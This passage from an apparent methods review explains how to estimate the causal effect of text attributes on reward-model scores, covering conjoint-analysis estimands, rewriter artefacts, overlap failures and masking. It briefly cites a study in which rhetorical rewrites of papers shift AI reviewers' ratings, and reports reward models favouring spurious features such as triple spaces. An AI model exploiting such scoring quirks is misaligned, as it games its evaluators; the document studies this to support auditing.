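Political scientists face the same dependence in conjoint experiments. Respondents choose between two hypothetical profiles, for example of presidential candidates, with randomly drawn attributes such as religion, profession and age. The usual estimand is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* to separate the influence of one attribute from that of the others. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, with the average taken over the joint distribution of the other attributes.

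Translated to a reward model, with c for the prompt and the non-focal text together, it becomes

AMCE = Σ [R(1, c) − R(0, c)] π(c), summed over all c.

This is the isolated effect with π in place of P*. The attribute's effect therefore depends partly on π, the distribution of everything else.

Most researchers have paid little attention to π. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reviewed articles from political science journals and found that 88% used a uniform distribution for every attribute, so that each combination was equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for the distribution they used.

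The main example in De la Cuesta and colleagues' paper is an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates. The estimated effect of being a woman on a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen was −0.09 percentage points, with an interval from −1.71 to 1.48. But two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, while De la Cuesta and colleagues could find only three among 296 actual Republican legislators who held either position. When they averaged over profiles that resembled members of Congress, being a woman was a disadvantage for Republicans and an advantage for Democrats. For presidential candidates, where gender interacted little with the other attributes, using realistic profiles hardly changed the result.

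The missing effect for Congress is similar to the 0.02 for lists. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that even a narrow interval around zero shows only that an attribute's average effect is weak, since positive and negative effects may cancel. The paper proposes testing whether the attribute matters for any combination of the other attributes.

A nonzero average can also mislead. An AMCE combines the direction of preferences with their intensity, so its sign can differ from the majority's preference, as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out. If adding a list raises the score by 2 points on 30% of prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 70%, the average effect is +0.25, even though the list lowers the score on most prompts. Reporting the share of pairs in which the attribute raised the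 score takes one extra line and makes this difference visible.

De la Cuesta and colleagues also derive the gap between the averages under two distributions. With conditional effects that stay the same, it reduces to

effect under target mix − effect under audit mix = Σ τ(v) [P*(v) − P(v)], summed over kinds v,

where P is the mix of kinds in the audit and P* the mix that the auditor cares about. The gap is zero if the two mixes match. It is also zero if τ is the same for every kind, because the bracketed differences add up to zero. In the running example, a target with only 10% how-to prompts gives 2 × (0.1 − 0.5) + (−1) × (0.9 − 0.5) = −1.2, which turns the effect of 0.5 into −0.7.

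An auditor who knows the target distribution can sample prompts from it directly, for instance from the product's logs. De la Cuesta and colleagues call this a confirmatory design. Their exploratory alternative randomises under another distribution and reweights afterwards, which is less precise but can estimate effects for several targets at once. The triple-space results can be reweighted in this way. The average effect would be −2.94 for a service whose users ask about Python and workplace emails in equal numbers, and 1.88 for one split equally between political opinions and conspiracy theories. If auditors publish the effect for each topic, readers can apply their own weights.

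Sometimes an auditor knows the share of each topic, language and prompt length, but not how often they occur together. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest drawing each feature independently in its known proportion. This would correctly estimate the effect of lists even if that effect varied with topic and length, as long as the differences between topics were the same at every length. The assumption is testable, but rather strong for text, because a very short request for code and a very long one may have little in common.

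Auditors don't always aim for a realistic distribution. A developer may want to know about a product that has no users yet, or about prompts that a language model will receive only in training. De la Cuesta and colleagues use invented distributions for such cases, for example one in which voters see each extra fact about a candidate 20% of the time and one in which they see it 80% of the time. The auditor needs to name the distribution and be able to defend it. Wang and colleagues used synthetic prompts because they had trouble extracting coherent topics from public chat logs, and they acknowledge that real users may ask different things.

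Reweighting the prompts does not change the responses, which in this audit came from six open models. An email written by a one-billion-parameter model is probably a poor stand-in for one that a current commercial model would draft. Even the effect within a topic is an average over the other content of these responses. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) makes the equivalent point for conjoint experiments, where the effect within a subgroup of profiles still depends on how the researcher randomised the other attributes.

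### Content for which the attribute has no meaning

Some responses have no conditional effect to estimate. The question about folding clothes, for example, had no sentiment to reverse. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading the rewrites, and use only datasets in which the attribute consistently has a clear meaning. Their main results on sentiment therefore come from film reviews, which nearly always express a sentiment. This limits the results to how a reward model treats film reviews, which few people ask a chatbot to write.

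Dropping individual responses is less drastic but still changes the population. For example, a set of 100 chatbot replies might include 50 that count as positive and 50 that don't, with 30 neutral questions in the second group. Suppose positive sentiment adds 0.6 points wherever it makes sense, but forcing the neutral questions to be positive produces a meaningless difference of 1.5 points.

| Treatment of the 30 neutral questions | Average effect | What it describes |
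|---|---|---|
| Include the forced rewrites | 0.87 | Nothing useful |
| Exclude them | 0.60 | The 70 replies that can express sentiment |
| Leave them as they are and count a change of zero | 0.42 | A policy of changing sentiment wherever possible, averaged over all 100 |

The last two rows measure different things, and an auditor could reasonably report either. Excluding the 30 questions also changes the balance between the groups, because all of them were untreated, as was the clothes question in the dataset that Reber and colleagues used. Positive replies now make up 71% of the population instead of 50%, so the ATT has more weight in the ATE, and the ATU describes only 20 replies.

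Hainmueller and colleagues faced the same choice when they generated profiles of immigrants for respondents to admit or reject. They allowed an immigrant to be fleeing persecution only if the country of origin made that plausible, and they gave doctors and research scientists at least two years of college. They argue that without such restrictions, respondents would face counterfactuals too unrealistic to evaluate meaningfully. An auditor can write similar rules, such as "exclude replies that consist only of a clarifying question", and apply them to the originals before scoring anything, because deciding after seeing the scores would make it too easy to discard inconvenient pairs.

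Many of the attributes that Wang and colleagues found make sense only within a topic. For example, a response can include a "Notes:" section in each docstring (the text that explains a function in a program) only if it contains code. Such attributes have no average effect over all prompts, so an audit can report only the effect conditional on the topic.

### Estimating conditional effects

The simplest method is to choose groups in advance, based on the prompt or the original response, and average the score differences within each group. The auditor should not base the groups on the rewrite, since the rewriter can alter anything in it.

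A regression does the same for several features at once. Let dᵢ be the score difference for pair i, and let Vᵢ be 1 for a how-to prompt and 0 for an opinion. The model is

dᵢ = α + βVᵢ + eᵢ.

In the running example, the effect on opinions is α = −1, and the effect on how-to answers is higher by β = 3. In conjoint studies, β is the average component interaction effect, which *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023) explains as the difference between two marginal effects. Other features can be added as extra terms. A feature with many levels, such as topic, needs a reference level, and the interaction estimates depend on which level the analyst chose. Reporting the effect for each topic is therefore safer than reporting a table of coefficients.

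Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, and neither are three rewrites of one response. The conjoint study of job seekers clusters its standard errors by respondent for this reason, and an auditor should cluster by prompt.

Comparing conditional effects takes a lot of data. If the prompts are split evenly between two kinds and the scores vary equally in both, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is twice that of the overall average effect. Detecting a difference as reliably as an average effect of the same size therefore takes about four times as many prompts.

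A common error when comparing topics is to check whether each effect's interval includes zero instead of estimating the difference between the effects. The effect of triple spaces was 0.25 on how-to guides and 0.41 on prompts from users who firmly believed a misconception, each with a margin of 0.31. Only the second interval excludes zero, but the effects differ by just 0.16, with a margin of about 0.44, so these results don't show that the reward model treats the spaces differently in the two topics. For lists, the effects on the how-to and broad prompts differ by 2.28, with a margin of about 0.31, so that contrast is real.

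Claims that an effect is absent also need a standard. The job-seeker study set in advance the largest change in an attribute's effect that would still count as negligible. If an auditor had set this bound at 0.2 points, the average effect of lists on the broad prompts would count as negligible, since its interval runs from −0.12 to 0.16. The effect of triple spaces on emotional support is 0.20 with a margin of 0.45, so the auditor should conclude that the sample was too small to tell whether the effect is negligible.

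Testing many topics produces false discoveries. If an attribute had no effect anywhere, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would still yield at least one significant result 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It is conservative, which Wang and colleagues accept because they care most about avoiding false positives.

For each topic, Wang and colleagues had a language model read sampled responses with their scores and propose attributes that might explain the high ones. They measured these attributes on batches of 16 or 32 prompts, kept the most promising, asked a language model for variations, and repeated the cycle, for a total of 320 candidates per topic. With so many candidates, some will look strong by luck in a small batch, and an estimate from the batch used to select them will be too high on average. Wang and colleagues therefore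 measured the finalists again on held-out prompts, and then measured the 17 that remained on a third set that no earlier step had used. Thirteen of the 17 had a statistically significant effect on the reward model.

Small batches can also miss effects. In one training batch, triple spaces raised the score by 0.41, less than half the 0.91 increase for the broader attribute "extra spacing between words". On the test prompts for the same topic, the three rewriters gave increases of 1.00 to 1.27.

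An auditor can let the data suggest how to group prompts. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) fits a separate set of effects for each of several clusters in conjoint data, and a similar method could find groups of prompts that nobody had thought of. Here too, the effects within those groups are trustworthy only if the auditor estimates them on prompts that were not used to form the groups.

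Grouping responses by their original score can make regression to the mean look like a difference in effect. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 120 machine-learning papers to change their rhetoric, for example how boldly they stated their novelty. When five AI reviewers rated the rewritten papers, ratings tended to rise for papers that had originally scored low and fall for those that had scored high. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since a high first rating is partly due to luck or details of wording, and both are lost in the rewrite. By contrast, when Li and colleagues grouped the papers by human reviewers' ratings, the ranking of the rhetorical changes by effect size was stable. An auditor who wants to know whether strong responses react differently from weak ones should likewise measure strength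 with something other than the score under study.

### Rewriter noise and real variation

A spread of score differences across responses may reflect differences in the effect or only differences in how the rewriter happened to phrase things. Repeated rewrites can separate the two. Write the score difference for response i on attempt j as

dᵢⱼ = τᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where τᵢ is the effect on that response and eᵢⱼ is the error from that attempt. If the errors are independent of each other and of the effects, the variance of d across responses is the variance of τ plus the variance of e, and the spread between attempts on the same response estimates the variance of e. Suppose that the differences have a variance of 1.0 across responses, and that repeated attempts on one response have a variance of 0.64. The effects themselves then have a variance of 0.36, and almost two thirds of the apparent variation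 is noise.

Topic averages are much less noisy. The 20 topic effects for triple spaces have a standard deviation of about 1.6, roughly ten times the typical standard error of 0.16, so chance alone can't explain the variation between topics. An auditor wouldn't need the rewriter for this attribute, because a one-line program can insert the spaces without changing anything else.

Repeating a rewrite with the same rewriter reveals only random errors. If the rewriter makes the same unwanted change every time, the attempts will agree and still be wrong. Using different rewriters is a stronger test, and the results of Wang and colleagues show how much estimates can depend on the choice of rewriter.

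| Attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Encourages the user to document observations | 1.73 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| Offers a silent version of each video idea | 3.06 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| Long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The rewriters agree when the attribute determines the exact edit, but disagree when it allows different edits. For example, a rewriter can produce long bullets by merging short ones or by writing new material. Quality checks did not reveal this disagreement. When GPT-5-mini graded whether the edits in each pair were minimal, every rewriter scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on at least 95% of its pairs.

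Wang and colleagues counted an effect as real only if at least two of the three rewriters provided evidence for it. They sorted the three p-values, doubled the middle one and applied the Bonferroni correction. Long bullets failed this test despite the figure of 6.37. Encouragement to document observations passed, although one rewriter's estimate was slightly negative.

GPT-5-mini's rewrites gave the largest estimate for all four attributes that failed, and for 12 of the 17 attributes overall, where about six would be expected by chance. GPT-5-mini was the only rewriter in the search stage, so the search probably favoured attributes that suited the way it rewrites text. Holding out rewriters corrects for this, but holding out prompts does not.

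### Artefacts that depend on the content

An artefact can also make an attribute's effect seem to vary with content when it doesn't. The earlier rewriter puts bold headings only in lists. Suppose that a list adds one point to every answer, and that the reward model gives a further point for bold headings in how-to answers but none in opinions. The RATE estimates are then 2 for how-to answers and 1 for opinions. If headings added the same number of points everywhere, both estimates would be too high by the same amount, but the difference between them would still be correct.

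RATE's additivity assumption allows an artefact's effect on the reward to depend on the prompt, but not on the rest of the answer. A reward model that rewarded bold headings only in answers with several steps would violate this assumption, but that alone would not necessarily bias the estimate. Both rewrites of a response contain the same steps, so if headings were equally likely in both, their expected contribution would still cancel. It doesn't cancel in the example above because headings appear in only one direction of rewriting.

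An artefact that interacts with the attribute can also hide real variation, even if the rewriter behaves identically in both directions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a list adds three points to careless writing and two to polished writing. If the original opinions are careless and the how-to answers are polished, the true effects are three and two points, but RATE estimates two for both.

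Comparing an original with a single rewrite, as Wang and colleagues did, doesn't protect against either sort of artefact. If the original responses on a topic are sloppy, the rewriter has more to repair, and the repairs would look like a stronger preference for the attribute. The printed pairs for triple spaces show no such repairs, but a rewriter who has to add new sentences has more opportunity to make them. The auditor can correct for this by making control rewrites separately for each kind of prompt. If the control rewrites add 0.6 points to how-to answers and nothing to opinions, the auditor should subtract 0.6 from the how-to effect only, because a correction averaged over all prompts would be wrong for both.

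## Estimating the effect from existing responses without rewriting

Each correction for rewriter artefacts requires more rewriting. An auditor could instead use what statisticians call adjustment, comparing existing responses that have the attribute with ones that lack it but are otherwise alike.

In the running example, comparing how-to answers with each other and opinions with each other gives effects of 2 and −1. Weighting these by the mix of prompts among the responses with a list gives the ATT of 1.4, and nobody had to rewrite anything. In general,

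ATT = Σ P(C = c | W = 1) × (E[R | W = 1, C = c] − E[R | W = 0, C = c]), summed over c,

where C is the prompt and the non-focal text, or as much of them as the auditor has measured. Replacing P(C = c | W = 1) with P(C = c) gives the ATE.

The formula is correct if C includes every confounder and the overlap condition holds. A confounder is a property that affects the score and occurs more often on one side of the comparison than on the other. The first condition is easier to meet for a reward model than for a human reader, because a reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, so every confounder is in the text.

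Adjusting for the kind of prompt would rarely be enough in a real audit. How-to answers with lists may cover more steps than those without, so the auditor adds the number of steps to C, then perhaps accuracy, tone and vocabulary. Since nobody knows when C includes every property it needs, the auditor might try to adjust for the whole text.

### Why the whole text cannot be the adjustment variable

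The probability of a list given the whole text is exactly 1 or 0, so overlap fails for every response. For a text with a list, the formula requires the mean score of identical texts without one. No such texts exist, so collecting more responses doesn't help.

Replacing the text with an embedding, a few hundred numbers that a language model produces to summarise it, may not help much either. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generated 607,500 texts with a language model, strengthening chosen features inside the model by varying amounts. The texts' embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether a text had much or little of the feature.

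The harm is easiest to see in an estimator that uses weights. The propensity score of a response is P(W = 1 | C), the probability that a response with its non-focal text has the attribute. To estimate the ATE, the auditor can weight each response with a list by 1/P(W = 1 | C) and each response without one by 1/(1 − P(W = 1 | C)). In the running example, the 10 opinions with a list have a propensity score of 0.2, so each counts five times and together they represent all 50 opinions. If only one of the 50 had a list, it would have to count 50 times. If that one response then scored 1 instead of 0 because of some detail of its wording, the estimated ATE would rise by half a point.

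A large representation can cause this problem even if it doesn't contain the attribute. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) studied texts such as clinical notes, where the treatment is something outside the text. In their simulation, treatment depended on one hidden variable and overlap was good. They then replaced that variable with many noisy proxies. The more proxies they used, the more of the estimated propensity scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. The effect is still recoverable in principle in this case, though the estimates are unstable. If the representation contains the attribute itself, the effect can't be recovered even in principle.

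Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, provide a simple way to measure the problem. Let B be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the attribute from the representation. A response with propensity score e contributes the smaller of e and 1 − e to this error rate. If e lies between α and 1 − α, that contribution is at least α, and so

share of responses with propensity scores between α and 1 − α ≤ B/α.

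Suppose a classifier uses embeddings to predict whether a response contains a list and is wrong on 1% of responses it hasn't seen. Then B is at most 0.01, so at most 10% of the responses have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9. An auditor can run this check before estimating any effect.

All the remedies discard some of the text. They have to remove what reveals the attribute but keep the confounders, which is difficult because confounders also predict the attribute.

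### Adjusting for two predicted scores

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call the violation apparent because adjustment doesn't need the whole text. They divide a text into a part that depends only on the attribute, a part that depends only on the writer's other choices, and a part that depends on both. For a list, these might be the bullets, the subject matter and the phrasing of the items. Their estimand is a controlled direct effect,

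CDE = E[ E[R | C, do(W = 1)] − E[R | C, do(W = 0)] | W = 1 ],

where C here consists of the subject matter and the phrasing, and "do" means that somebody sets the attribute instead of merely observing it. The outer mean runs over texts that have the attribute, so the CDE describes the same group as the ATT. It can still differ from the ATT, because it keeps the phrasing that the items had in the list, while a writer who turned the list into prose would probably rephrase them. An auditor who compared a CDE with a rewrite estimate of the ATE would be comparing different groups of responses and possibly different changes to the text.

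Gui and Veitch assume that the text contains all the confounders, that overlap holds given C, and that readers always perceive the attribute the writer intended. The last assumption is safe for lists but less so for flattery.

The analyst doesn't have to specify which words belong to C. Instead, the analyst trains a model to predict two scores for each text, Q(1) if it had the attribute and Q(0) if it did not. Gui and Veitch prove that adjusting for this pair is enough, because texts with the same pair are alike in everything that affects the expected score. The attribute is also much harder to predict from the pair than from the whole text. The analyst estimates propensity scores from the pair and combines them with the predictions so that the error of the predictions only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the sample size n grows. An estimate from the predictions alone needs the error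 to shrink faster than n^(−1/2) for its usual confidence interval to be valid.

The reward model has already scored each response as it stands, so the auditor only has to estimate the other score in the pair. For a response with a list, this is the score it would get without the list, and the predictive model can be trained to estimate it only on responses without lists. The auditor no longer needs the missing text but does need a good prediction of its score.

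To test the method, Gui and Veitch took 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, treated a five-star rating as the attribute, and simulated outcomes with a true effect of 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the average absolute bias of their estimator was at most 0.114. Estimates from predictions alone had biases of up to 0.563, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect at most 2% of the time. The new estimator's intervals contained it 57% to 87% of the time, still short of 95%.

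They also analysed complaints to a US consumer protection agency to estimate whether a polite complaint is more likely to get a response within 15 days. The naive difference was −3.8 percentage points, and the adjusted estimate was +20 points. The true effect is unknown, but the results show that even the sign of an estimate can depend on adjustment.

### Weights, predictions and omitted text

Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect, which holds the distribution of non-focal text fixed, with a doubly robust estimator. It uses a predicted score g(W, C) and a weight γ(W, C):

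estimate = mean of [g(1, C) − g(0, C)] over the target texts + mean of γ(W, C) × (R − g(W, C)) over the observed responses.

The auditor has to choose the target texts. If the targets are the whole collection (the all-text version), the estimand corresponds to the ATE, and the weight is 1/P(W = 1 | C) for a response with the attribute and −1/P(W = 0 | C) for one without it. If the targets are only the responses with the attribute (the treated-text version), the estimand corresponds to the ATT, and the weight is 1/P(W = 1) for those responses and −P(W = 1 | C) / [P(W = 0 | C) × P(W = 1)] for the others.

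The second term can correct a bad prediction. Suppose the auditor of the 100 responses uses a model that ignores the kind of prompt. It predicts 4.0 for every response with a list and 1.4 for every response without one, so the first term is 2.6, the naive difference. The weights are correct, and the table shows their contribution in the all-text version.

| Responses | Number | Score minus prediction | Weight | Total |
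|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to, with a list | 40 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Opinion, with a list | 10 | −4.0 | 5 | −200 |
| How-to, without a list | 10 | 1.6 | −5 | −80 |
| Opinion, without a list | 40 | −0.4 | −1.25 | 20 |

The totals add up to −210, or −2.1 per response, and 2.6 − 2.1 = 0.5, the correct ATE. The estimator would also be correct if the predictions were right and the weights were wrong, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. But the predictions and the weights rely on the same measured C, so they can both be wrong if C omits the number of steps and that number matters.

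The two versions require different amounts of overlap. The all-text version requires a plausible counterpart for every response, but a one-word answer to a question about the capital of France has no plausible counterpart with a list. The treated-text version only requires the probability of a list to stay below 1, so that every response with a list has a counterpart in prose. The treated-text version is the safer choice for an attribute that writers use only where it fits.

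Since no practical representation captures all the non-focal text, Lin and colleagues adapt a bound on the resulting bias:

bias² ≤ σ² × ν² × k_R² × k_W².

Here σ² is the mean squared error of the predicted scores, and ν² is the mean squared weight, which grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst chooses k_R and k_W to express how much the omitted text could add to the predictions and to the weights. In the running example, ν² is 6.25. If only one opinion in 50 had a list and only one how-to answer in 50 lacked one, ν² would be about 51, and the possible bias would nearly triple with the other terms unchanged.

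Human readers disagree, which increases σ² no matter how well the representation captures the text. A reward model with fixed weights adds no such noise, so its σ² reflects only what the representation leaves out or the predictive model fails to learn. The bound should therefore be tighter in an audit than in a survey.

Richer representations usually lower σ² and raise ν². Lin and colleagues weigh the two against each other using a robustness value, the absolute estimate divided by σν. In a test with Amazon reviews, they simulated helpfulness votes from ten categories of words and estimated the effect of one category while adjusting for between two and nine of the others. Each added category tended to bring the estimate closer to the true effect, and the robustness value rose even though overlap got worse.

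Results were less clear on real text. In Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial provided a benchmark, one embedding had much worse overlap than any other representation. Reducing it to 200 dimensions moved its estimate from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside. However, every method's confidence interval included both the trial result and zero, so the data can't establish which representation was best.

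To find realistic values for k_R and k_W, Lin and colleagues removed variables they knew were relevant, such as words about exercise, and measured the loss in explanatory power. An auditor could do the same with the number of steps. If dropping it barely changes the estimate, an unmeasured property would have to matter far more than steps do to reverse the conclusion.

### Masking the words that define the attribute

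Neubrander and colleagues remove the words that define the attribute before a model learns any representation. For positive and negative reviews, these are words such as "loved" and "hated". Their estimand averages over all documents, like the all-text version of the isolated effect:

τ = E[R(1, Z) − R(0, Z)],

where Z stands for the confounders. The representation must retain everything in Z that matters for the score, and the attribute must be recognisable from the text.

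Their guarantee concerns overlap. If the masked text provides no further information about the attribute once Z is known, and the propensity scores given Z all lie between α and 1 − α, then the propensity scores given any representation of the masked text lie in the same range. Deleting the defining words can satisfy the first condition when the representation only counts words. Deletion suits language models less well because they use word order and context, so for these models Neubrander and colleagues replace each defining word with a mask symbol. The guarantee then no longer applies, because the pattern of masks may reveal the attribute, as when a column of masked bullets still looks like a list. The researchers partly avoid this problem by training the model on masked text and then applying it to the originals.

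Lists are harder to mask than sentiment. After the bullets are removed, short parallel items with no connecting words would still show that the text was a list. The auditor has to decide whether that style is part of the attribute, and so should also be masked, or part of the non-focal text.

In 1,000 simulations with word counts, representations of the full text gave propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 for 99.98% of documents. Masking reduced that share to 1.7%. A harder test used about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health products, a fine-tuned language model and simulated outcomes. The table compares masking with a version of Gui and Veitch's estimator that caps extreme propensity scores. "Usable overlap" is the median share of reviews with scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

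| Outcome and confounding | Naive bias | Masking bias | Gui and Veitch bias | Usable overlap, masking | Usable overlap, Gui and Veitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0.169 | 96.0% | 2.2% |
| Binary, high | 0.235 | 0.100 | 0.191 | 97.7% | 2.2% |
| Continuous, low | 0.606 | −0.043 | 0.142 | 87.0% | 2.9% |
| Continuous, high | 1.060 | −0.067 | 0.163 | 87.9% | 5.5% |

Masking had the smallest bias in every row, although with a binary outcome and strong confounding, more than 40% of the naive bias remained. The test favoured masking because Neubrander and colleagues extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so masking could not remove any information needed to adjust for them. In an audit of flattery, masking "great question" might also hide part of the response's warmth.

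Removing everything that predicts the attribute would be a mistake, because it can also remove the confounder. In the running example, the confounder is the kind of prompt, which would be erased because how-to prompts predict lists. When Neubrander and colleagues erased all linear information about the attribute from the representation, overlap was nearly perfect, but the estimates were the same as the naive difference.

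This is a reason for caution about Feldman and colleagues' remedy, which subtracts from each dimension of the embedding whatever the attribute predicts about it. In the running example, subtracting what the attribute predicts about the kind of prompt and then fitting a linear regression would return 2.6. Their theorem limits the bias to 2Lδ, where δ is the difference in non-focal text that remains between the groups after adjustment and L is how strongly the outcome can vary with that text. But δ is large if the subtraction removes a confounder. The method greatly reduced bias in their simulations, but the simulations could not reveal this problem because they generated the outcomes from the embeddings after subtraction. They also ensured that the same source texts appeared in both groups, a safeguard that an auditor of existing responses doesn't have.

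### Internal representations of a generating model

In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) take the representation from a language model that produces the text. For existing texts, they prompt an open model such as Llama 3 to repeat each one exactly and record the model's internal activity, H. If the model always chooses its most probable next word, H determines the text, so it must contain every confounder.

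H also contains the attribute, so it can't be the adjustment variable either. Imai and Nakamura train a neural network to compress H into a smaller summary f(H), which they call a deconfounder, and to predict the outcome from that summary separately for texts with and without the attribute. They estimate propensity scores from f(H) only after training this network. Their estimand is the ATE, with the confounding features held fixed. The method relies on an assumption they call separability, that the confounding features neither determine the attribute nor change with it. Military service in a politician's biography plausibly satisfies this assumption, but helpfulness and the amount of information in an answer do not.

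The simulations used 4,000 generated biographies. When separability held, the estimator had less bias than the alternatives, and its 95% intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time. When the attribute and the confounder were two topics with many words in common, every method failed, and the propensity scores from f(H) clustered near zero, which an analyst can treat as a warning.

Imai and Nakamura also reanalysed the survey in which 1,886 people rated biographies from 0 to 100. They estimated that mentioning military service raised ratings by 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Gui and Veitch's method gave 45.7 points, which is hard to believe on this scale, and all 5,291 observations had propensity scores below 0.01 or above 0.99 under that method. Predictions alone gave −4.3 points. Only 7% of the observations mentioned military service, which made the effect hard to estimate.

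Imai and Nakamura attribute the older method's trouble to training the representation to predict the attribute as well as the outcome, because a representation that does this well destroys overlap. Neubrander and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from their own tests, in which a method trained without the attribute objective gave estimates close to the naive difference. They think the representation may not learn the confounders without that objective, so they keep it and use masking to prevent the loss of overlap. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same data. Because a reward model's scores are noiseless, a confounder that affects them should be easier to learn from the scores alone, which gives an auditor a reason to prefer Imai and Nakamura's approach.

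In practice, H is also not guaranteed to contain everything. The full record of internal activity is very large, so they keep only the 4,096 numbers for the last word fragment as an approximation. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, show that the choice of representation can reverse the estimated effect. They estimated whether censorship of a Chinese social media post makes later censorship of the same user more likely, adjusting for the content of the post. The estimated effect was positive with representations from two generating models and a recent general-purpose embedding, but negative with Sentence-BERT, an older embedding.

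The reward model's final internal layer is an unsuitable representation to adjust for in an audit. Many reward models compute the score directly from that layer, so two responses with the same values there have the same score. Adjusting for those values would give an effect of zero for every attribute.

### Naive and rewrite estimates on the same responses

In the two resampling tests described earlier, Reber and colleagues increased the correlation between two attributes until one predicted the other perfectly. The naive difference changed as the correlation increased, while RATE's estimates stayed nearly constant. In the HelpSteer test of helpfulness and complexity, the single-rewrite estimates also stayed nearly constant, though they varied more than RATE's. Each dataset in the test of length and sentiment had 9,374 film reviews, or 9,148 in the published counts, which leave out reviews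 longer than 512 tokens.

Both tests kept each attribute's overall frequency at 50%, which limits what a constant estimate can show. Suppose helpfulness adds 3 points to a complex response and 1 point to a simple one. A perfect method would find the following averages.

| Helpful responses that are complex | ATT | ATU | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

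Because half of all responses are complex in every row, the ATE is the plain average of 3 and 1. A constant estimate is therefore good evidence that the correlation did not bias RATE, but we can't tell from it whether the effect of helpfulness depends on complexity. For that, we would need to see whether the ATT and the ATU diverge. If the resampling had also raised the overall share of complex responses from 50% to 80%, the correct ATE would have risen from 2.0 to 2.6.

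In the first of these datasets, an auditor who adjusted for complexity would have a mean squared weight of 4. This would rise to about 21 in the dataset where 95% of the helpful responses were complex. In the last dataset, adjustment would be impossible because none of the helpful responses were simple. RATE still produced an estimate there because the rewriter wrote the missing kinds of response.

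Reber and colleagues compared the methods on several leading reward models using unaltered data, expressing effects in standard deviations. The naive differences were much larger than the RATE estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. The RATE estimates indicated that the new model had improved less on length than it had seemed to, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

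The gap between the two estimates may reflect more than confounding. Part of it may come from differences between prompts, whose baseline scores are partly arbitrary. Part may come from the rewriter, since texts that it returns unchanged, or whose content it deletes and can't restore, pull RATE's estimate towards zero, which is a particular concern for helpfulness. For length, the rewriter often added words without adding much information, whereas long answers in the original data probably contained more information, so both estimates could be correct but for different kinds of length. Reber and colleagues also didn't include an adjusted estimate as a baseline, so their results show that rewriting improves on a raw comparison, but not that it improves on the adjustment methods.

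### Choosing between artificial and real text

Rewriting carries over each response's content, so the auditor doesn't need to know or model the confounders. It also works without overlap and is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But the auditor has to trust artificial text, some of which no writer would produce. Adjustment compares only existing responses, so it can't introduce a rewriter's polish, but it relies on overlap in those responses and on a representation that nobody can prove complete.

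The choice between adjustment and rewriting often depends on the attribute. None of the responses sampled by Wang and colleagues had triple spaces between words, so adjustment could not estimate the effect of triple spacing, but a one-line program can insert the spaces perfectly. Both methods work for lists in how-to answers, provided that enough of those answers are in prose. Neither works very well for helpfulness, because a rewriter tends to destroy content when it makes an answer less helpful, and an auditor who adjusts must decide whether length and detail are confounders or part of being helpful.

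Overlap still matters when a language model rewrites the text. Feldman and colleagues adjust the outcomes of texts they generated themselves, because changing one feature also changes related ones. An auditor could do the same with rewrites by measuring side effects such as bold headings and comparing pairs with and without them. This works if the headings appear in some of the rewritten lists and some of the prose versions. If the rewriter puts them in every list and never in prose, headings predict lists perfectly, and adjustment fails just as it does for the original texts.

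The methods can also be used to check each other. To test separability, Imai and Nakamura suggest having a person or a language model alter only the attribute, then checking whether the estimate from the altered texts matches the one from the originals. In a survey, the drawback is that somebody must collect new ratings, but getting new scores from a reward model takes almost no effort.

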